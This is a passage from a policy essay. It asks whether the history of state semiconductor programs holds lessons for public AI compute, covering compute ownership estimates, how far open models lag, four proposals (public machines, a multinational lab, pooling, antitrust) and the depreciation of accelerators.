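The CHIPS Act is harder to classify. Its largest awards went to companies already near the leading edge, but without Intel there would be two suppliers of the most advanced logic chips instead of three. The grant is only partly responsible for the third supplier, since Intel had announced its 2-nanometer-class process in 2021, before the law passed. TSMC's award moved some production out of Taiwan but did not change the company's market share.

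China has paid to keep a competitor in business. According to OECD estimates that Bown and Wang cite, SMIC received government support worth more than 30% of its revenue over five years. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) found SMIC closing in on Samsung for second place. SMIC's revenue has reached a record, but its market share has stayed at 5% to 6% since 2024 because TSMC has grown faster.

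Japan's Rapidus would be a fourth company at the leading edge if it reaches volume production. The state programs that increased competition all backed a firm new to the market. But this is partly true by definition, and the histories leave out most of the new firms that failed.

### Who owns AI compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then ship them abroad. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so the typical chip in China is much slower than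 elsewhere.

Smuggling makes China's share of the world's AI computing power uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, implying a total of roughly 2 million. Stanford's survey puts the world total at 17.1 million. If both totals refer to about the same date, the uncertainty about smuggling alone would put China's share between 10% and 17%.

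Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

These estimates start from chipmakers' revenue and divide it among buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows how much judgment this takes. Analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centers brought in about 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data center sales was 21% to 22%. For Meta, Epoch AI raised the analysts' 11% to about 13% for 2025, because the lower figure implied that Meta had spent a shrinking share of its investment budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom. The estimates also leave out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that outside investors may own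 some of the chips it assigns to a technology company.

A standard index of concentration adds up the squares of companies' market shares. American antitrust guidelines from 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. TSMC's 75% share alone contributes 5,625 to the index for foundries. If the four companies other than Google split their 46% of AI compute evenly, all five would together contribute about 1,150. By this measure, companies have far more choice when renting compute than when having advanced chips made.

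The companies that develop the best models often use chips that others own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each leading developer was using in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
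| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is among the more certain ones because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between AI research, advertising and other work. The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 36% of Stanford's world total. This agrees with Epoch AI's view that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, though their share may grow.

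### How far open and Chinese models trail

AI capability is less concentrated than compute. Anyone can download an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer has published its trained parameters. Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by how long ago the best closed model reached the best open model's current score.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, as measured by its index of many benchmarks. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

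The lag is longer in some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with closed models on hacking and related tasks. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Dan Wang's *America and China*, an essay in Freedom Frequency, puts Chinese laboratories in general six to nine months behind and the American compute advantage at about seven to one.

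These comparisons cover only released models, so they miss any stronger model that a company keeps for its own use. The lag they show is somewhat shorter than compute alone would predict. In the earlier calculation, where effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a seven-to-one disadvantage produces a lag of log(7) ÷ log(12) years, or about nine months. Rented foreign chips and the spread of methods between laboratories could both explain the difference. A company that downloads an open model still needs compute to run it for many users, so it still depends partly on the large cloud companies.

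### Four proposals

Shared public compute is the most modest proposal. Its supporters expect systems such as Isambard-AI and the proposed National AI Research Resource in the United States to let universities and small firms work without relying on the large companies. The AI Now Institute objects that the American plan offers no structural remedy for market concentration and may worsen it, because public money spent on cloud services would go to the companies whose power the plan is meant to offset.

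A government can avoid part of this problem by owning the machine, as Britain does through the University of Bristol, although it still buys Nvidia's chips. The better reply to the AI Now Institute is that broad access to research is worth having even if the market stays concentrated. This modest aim fits the size of Britain's machine, Isambard-AI. Its accelerators are each roughly equal to an H100, so the whole machine has about 0.3% of the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025.

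A multinational laboratory would pool more money. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, made the comparison when she announced the AI gigafactories in 2025. Such a laboratory could publish what it learned and give smaller countries a share in a machine none of them could afford alone.

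But CERN has no commercial rival that spends a hundred times as much, as an AI laboratory with its budget would. CERN's budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, about 1% of what Meta plans to invest in 2026. Joint decisions are also slow, as the extended gigafactory deadline showed. Supporters can reply that the laboratory need not compete on products. The records of imec and the Japanese basic-research consortia support a laboratory for basic or safety research over one that tries to build the most capable model.

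Governments could pool compute in a national or allied project. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Pooling could reduce the allies' dependence on a few American companies if they shared control of the project. It also appeals to people who fear that a rival will pool first. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in compute over China at nine to one, but considers whether China might pool its compute when the United States could not.

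According to Epoch AI's figures, a single project using all of China's 2 million H100 equivalents would have slightly more computing power than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. China could not commit every chip, since many serve customers, and half of the total would be less than Anthropic had.

The same figures suggest that the United States would gain about six months by merging the five leading developers. Together they had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone, which is worth log(3.5) ÷ log(12) years in the earlier calculation. But five competing developers would become one, and whoever controlled the project would control the most capable AI with no domestic rival to expose its mistakes. Defenders can answer that governments could supervise one project more easily than five, and that allies with a vote could restrain one another. It is uncertain whether they would, since even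 Sematech, which shared only manufacturing research, at first kept its results from outsiders.

Antitrust and access rules would leave the companies separate and limit what the largest can do. Regulators could block mergers or require cloud companies to offer rivals the same terms as their own AI divisions. An equal-terms rule would matter most to Anthropic, which rents much of its compute from Google, a direct competitor. Cloud companies would probably build less under such a rule, since they would have less reason to buy accelerators they must share. OpenAI and Anthropic have also obtained a great deal of compute without one.

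Supporters of access rules can point to the 1956 settlement that opened up AT&T's patents. AT&T kept its laboratory, and the new chip industry grew quickly. The precedent is limited, however, because any number of firms can use a patent at once, while an accelerator that one developer is using is unavailable to others. Rules on equal treatment would therefore do little to relieve a shortage, but they could stop a cloud company from using the shortage against a rival.

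### Where the aims conflict

Export controls also change who has market power. They leave Chinese buyers with fewer alternatives to Huawei and SMIC, and Counterpoint Research attributes SMIC's record revenue partly to strong local demand. Outside China, the November 2026 rule favors companies with American headquarters, so a Malaysian data center company may have to wait for a license while Microsoft does not. The rule may reduce smuggling, but it also gives an advantage to the companies that already own most of the world's AI compute. Nobody has yet measured that advantage.

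Publishing model weights spreads capability more cheaply than any public program, but it also gives that capability to adversaries and lets users remove a model's safeguards. The strongest open models are Chinese, so a country that adopts them to avoid relying on American companies would rely on Chinese developers instead. A pooled allied project would also have to decide whether to publish its model's weights. Publishing them would give up much of the lead the project was set up to gain, while keeping them secret would replace a few powerful companies with one powerful project.

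## How far the comparison between chip programs and AI compute holds

The case for applying chip history to AI compute is that state money helped some countries build chip industries and might do the same for AI, since compute is also expensive, strategically important and concentrated in a few hands. In the successful chip programs, the subsidized firms improved by producing, other domestic firms benefited, foreign suppliers kept supplying, customers rejected poor products, and the gains outlasted the subsidy. Compute programs meet these conditions only in part.

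### Who learns when a state buys accelerators

A subsidized foundry makes more wafers, and its unit costs fall as it gains experience. When a state buys Nvidia accelerators, TSMC makes the wafers and gains the experience. If the purchase raised TSMC's cumulative output of a chip by 1%, a learning rate of 22% (the fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative output) would cut its unit cost by about 0.4%, and any price cut would go to every customer. While TSMC can't meet demand, the purchase may not raise output at all, because another buyer would have taken the chips. A state that buys domestic accelerators, as China does, gives its own foundry the experience, but it has to accept weaker chips.

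Data center operators learn different skills, and a Swiss project gives the most detailed account of them. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how a public supercomputing center trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The main run took about three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours. Early runs were erratic for reasons that had little to do with the model. Other scientists' work slowed the shared storage, so engineers moved the training data to faster drives. A Linux bug patched in 2022 kept crashing the computers because the center's newest approved version still contained it. A fault in Nvidia's software made large jobs almost certain to fail at startup. The engineers eventually ran the model on 4,096 accelerators at about 80% of the speed perfect scaling would have given.

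Some of what they learned stayed in Switzerland, where the center's staff now know how to arrange data for a long training run and diagnose a slowdown, and are building tools to reject faulty computers before a job begins. Suppliers learned from the work too, since staff from Nvidia and from HPE, which built the machine, co-wrote the paper. One repair also went into a networking library that anyone can use. The paper covers a single campaign and was written by the people who ran it, so it can't show how much cheaper a second campaign would be.

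Companies that rent computers also learn to use them more efficiently, but the improvement seems to stop. In *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies*, Brand, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 100,000 cloud customers and more than a billion virtual machines, the portions of a server that cloud companies rent out. They counted compute as wasted if a customer never used a machine or rented a larger one than it needed at its busiest moment. New customers were 33% more productive after one year and 44% after four, with no gains after that.

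A 44% gain lets a company do the same work with about 31% less compute. Over the same four years, a foundry that doubled its cumulative output every year would cut its unit cost by 63% and still be improving. The cloud study covers ordinary processors rather than accelerators and leaves out gains from better-written software. Model developers may learn most from improving their software, data and training methods, but nobody seems to have estimated a learning rate for that work.

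### Where the benefits go

Knowledge from chip programs spread abroad, and memory makers learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones. Knowledge from open compute projects spreads at least as easily. The Swiss center published its methods, so an engineer in Singapore can use them as readily as one in Zurich. The benefits are more likely to stay in the country when knowledge moves with people, as it did when ITRI's engineers left for Taiwanese companies.

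Knowledge about using compute spreads slowly even within one company. Brand and colleagues found that new divisions of experienced cloud customers started out less productive than the rest of the company and had to improve on their own. A government therefore can't assume that companies will learn from one another just because they rent time in the same national data center.

Sharing a machine can also harm the other users. When the Apertus team prepared its training text, it slowed the storage that other scientists relied on. Researchers also checked so many websites from the center that internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack, and a block on the center's addresses would have cut off unrelated projects. The center has since changed its procedures, which will benefit later users. Waste heat is one benefit that certainly stays local. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) report in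 *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* that France's public supercomputer Jean Zay supplies enough of it to heat about 1,500 new homes.

The AI Now Institute made a broader objection to the Biden administration's programs, arguing that officials had not explained why more compute would produce innovation, resilience or competition, or why any of these would serve the public. This criticism is fair for programs judged by how many accelerators they install, but it applies less to a program with a defined use, such as building a model for a language that companies neglect.

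### Whether foreign suppliers keep selling

RCA could not take back the training it had given Taiwan's engineers. A country that buys accelerators also keeps them if its relations with the supplier worsen, but it must return to the supplier for each new generation.

Chip suppliers already have to choose among customers. IFP, an American think tank, cites reports that Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity from its H200 chip to the newer Rubin series to meet American demand, while cloud companies' backlogs grew. IFP uses this to argue against sales to China, but friendly governments compete for the same capacity.

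Competition for AI compute may get harder. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth can continue without a much larger economy. But it also reports that GPU rental prices had already risen by about 30% by May 2026, and public programs have to pay those prices too.

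Governments can also change the terms, as Washington did in November when it began to require licenses for chips going to five more countries. Buying access to foreign models instead of chips doesn't avoid the problem. Kreps (2026), in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, notes that the Trump administration placed export controls on advanced AI models and later withdrew some of those controls. A foreign company can end access to a model overnight, but accelerators in a domestic data center keep running, which gives a country a few years to find another supplier.

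### Whether customers impose discipline

Early American chipmakers had a buyer that could tell whether their product solved its problem. Kreps writes that Texas Instruments built two equivalent computers for the Air Force, one from 9,000 separate components and the other from 587 integrated circuits. The second computer had fewer connections that could fail, which was what the Air Force wanted. A ministry that buys accelerators for other people to use has no comparable test.

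Charging users does not guarantee that they use compute efficiently. The cloud customers in the study by Brand and colleagues paid for every hour, yet they would have needed about 35% less compute if all of them had been as efficient as the best. Some public machines are heavily used. Léobet and colleagues put average use of Jean Zay's newest accelerators at about 88%, though one of the three researchers works for the institute that runs the machine. In India's program, by contrast, users were running only 22% of the GPUs that suppliers had committed. A heavily used machine may also still be running poor projects.

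In Switzerland, the discipline came from the Apertus team, which had a deadline and needed thousands of accelerators for months at a time. Its work exposed faults that standard tests would probably have missed. A public program could create similar pressure by giving a large share of its capacity to a few ambitious projects, though smaller users would then have less.

### How long accelerators last

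Companies used to write off steel mills and railroads over 40 to 45 years. The large cloud companies write off AI hardware over five or six years, and an investor quoted by Fortune (2026) thinks its actual useful life is much shorter. Estimates range from one year to about ten, mostly because they measure different things.

Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the chips' useful life at one to three years. The evidence for the low end is thin, since it comes from an unnamed Google chip architect's view of how soon heavily used chips fail. At Jean Zay, accelerators do intensive work for five or six years and lighter work for several more. Kshirsagar's argument about obsolescence is stronger. Nvidia's Blackwell chips run models four to five times as fast as the H100, so an owner with limited electricity may benefit from replacing chips that still work.

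Epoch AI measured how long chips remain useful for the largest training runs. For the five most recent designs that developers appeared to have stopped using for such runs, the median time between a chip's release and its last use in training one of the ten largest models of the day was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. This is the best estimate for a government that wants to train frontier models, though it is based on only five designs.

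Resale prices also fall steeply. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found Nvidia's A100 on eBay for $1,900 nearly six years after its release, down 84%, and the older V100 for $60, down more than 99%. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) adds that few buyers have the power, cooling and expertise to run used chips, so a government can't count on recovering much by selling them.

Companies disagree about how long their servers will last. In 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some servers from six years to five because AI was advancing so quickly, according to company filings quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta lengthened its estimate the same year, according to the National Law Review. Better software is part of the case for longer lives. The research firm Alpine Macro, cited in Fortune (2025), said that new software had made the A100 two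 to three times as fast as at its release, and that older chips are often good enough for answering users' requests.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that the short life of AI hardware matters less than it seems, because a new data center usually earns back its cost within a few quarters. A public machine that is free to use earns nothing toward its replacement, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Kshirsagar's proposal that state-supported projects disclose their replacement schedules and costs would be useful for such machines.

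Models trained on the chips lose value even faster. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examined 141 versions of text models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral and found a median service life of 16 months. Developers typically announced a version's retirement 11 months after releasing it, and by then its share of use had fallen to 2.5% of its peak. A public model for a neglected language might last longer because fewer rivals would replace it, but these data cover only commercial models.

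Chip programs, like AI compute programs, paid for assets that aged quickly, since a generation of memory chips lasted only three to five years. But when a generation ended, Korea's chipmakers had engineers and revenue to put into the next one, whereas a country that buys accelerators is left with more skilled operators and has to buy replacements when the hardware ages.

### A shrinking share of world compute

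A country that buys AI compute only once can quickly lose most of its share of the world's stock. For example, if it buys 1% of the stock and the stock then doubles every year, its share falls to one eighth of 1% after three years.

Actual growth has been faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Its more recent *Data Insights* estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing that fast, the stock's growth will approach the same rate. The table applies these rates to the country's 1% over three years, the 3.9 years that chips last at the frontier, and the six years that Jean Zay's accelerators may spend in intensive use.

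| Yearly growth of world stock | Share after 3 years | Share after 3.9 years | Share after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.125% | 0.067% | 0.016% |
| 2.5 times | 0.064% | 0.028% | 0.004% |
| 3 times | 0.037% | 0.014% | 0.001% |

Keeping a 1% share of the world's AI compute would be expensive. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so the country would start with 200,000, which would cost $6 billion at roughly $30,000 each. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, the historical rate according to Epoch AI, the country would have to spend about $7 billion in the first year, $13 billion in the second and $26 billion in the third, before paying for buildings or electricity. The first year alone would cost more than twice what Britain plans to spend on public compute by 2030.

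Whether the falling share matters depends on the country's aim. The 200,000 accelerators can do as much work in the third year as in the first, and more if software improves. They are no less useful to a climate scientist when Microsoft builds another data center, but a developer competing to train the best model is worse off because it has to keep up with its rivals' compute.

### Three other comparisons

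A government could treat AI compute as a research facility, like a telescope or a particle accelerator, instead of as an industry like chipmaking. It would then size the machine to researchers' needs, regardless of how much compute exists worldwide. Training Lucie, a French open model with 7 billion parameters, took 574,564 GPU-hours, about 5% of a year's capacity on the Jean Zay supercomputer's 1,456 H100s. This approach requires a steady budget, a new machine every five or six years, and permanent staff. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities held a shrinking share of AI supercomputing. This is not a problem for most science, but it leaves public researchers unable to test methods at the scale companies use.

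Governments could also model a compute strategy on strategic reserves. Countries store oil for emergencies, and the oil is still useful decades later. A warehouse of V100s would have lost nearly all its value in eight years, and the chips would have been useless in a crisis without a data center ready to run them. A better reserve is the right to take over machines that are already working. To speed up the Apertus run, engineers at the Swiss center moved computers from one scientific platform to another by changing labels in the management software, though the process still needed manual work. A government that wants a reserve should spend little on spare hardware. It could pay data centers for priority in an emergency and write the same condition into the rules for public machines.

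The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, by spreading it through the whole economy. In his view, engineering skills matter more for this than dominance in one leading industry. His cases include Japan, which led the world in memory chips but did not spread computers through its economy as widely as the United States did.

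Evidence from cloud computing gives Ding's view some support. *Cloud Computing and Firm Productivity* associates cloud adoption with about 6.9% higher sales in the long run, and the effect grows over time. Companies that adopt new technology may be better run to begin with, though the study uses several methods to correct for this. Brand and colleagues calculate that bringing all firms up to the efficiency of those at the 80th percentile would cut compute use by 21%, which is equivalent to a 27% increase in compute without buying any chips.

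Under the diffusion view, public money should go first to training engineers and helping ordinary companies adopt AI, and the compute could be rented, even from abroad. India's idle GPUs are consistent with this. The weakness of this view is that a supplier's government could cut off the foreign cloud services or models that companies rely on. Some public capacity at home is a sensible hedge, but it can be much smaller than what a country would need to compete at the frontier.

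### Whether history is a guide at all

The most obvious reason to doubt that the chip record applies to AI is the amount of private money now involved. American agencies could once dominate the market for integrated circuits with a few million dollars. Epoch AI expects world spending on AI chips and data centers to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's output. Kreps concedes that the comparison between chips and AI "is not exact", because private companies built frontier AI and the government is their customer rather than their sponsor. An agency that buys a small fraction of a company's output can't steer that company the way the Air Force steered Texas Instruments.

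Private investment in AI compute makes some lessons from the chip programs more relevant, though, because a subsidy is likely to add less when companies would build more on their own. Private money also paid for much of the chip industry's growth in Japan and Korea. The record of the chip programs is a poor guide to how far a state can direct frontier AI, but it is still useful for understanding how a subsidy can be wasted.

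The stronger objection to the comparison is that AI may do a growing share of research and chip design, which would make compute a direct source of new knowledge. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. If AI does take on more of the research, countries that buy accelerators would learn from using them after all. A country with more accelerators could pull ahead faster than any chipmaker did, and learning rates estimated from 1974 to 2019 would be poor forecasts.

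However, spending on agents measures use rather than results, and researchers may be giving them work of decreasing value. Better chip designs also still have to wait for factories. TSMC took more than three years to get from breaking ground in Arizona to volume production. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading developers absorb the rest of the world's compute and want to keep quadrupling their own, capital spending would have to more than double every year. It thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

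This reply is fairly strong for the next few years and weaker after that, since AI may eventually speed up factory construction too. But rapid acceleration would not favor governments' current programs. If compute produces research, the gains go mostly to whoever has the most compute at the time, and the 200,000 accelerators in the illustration would have been about a ninth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.
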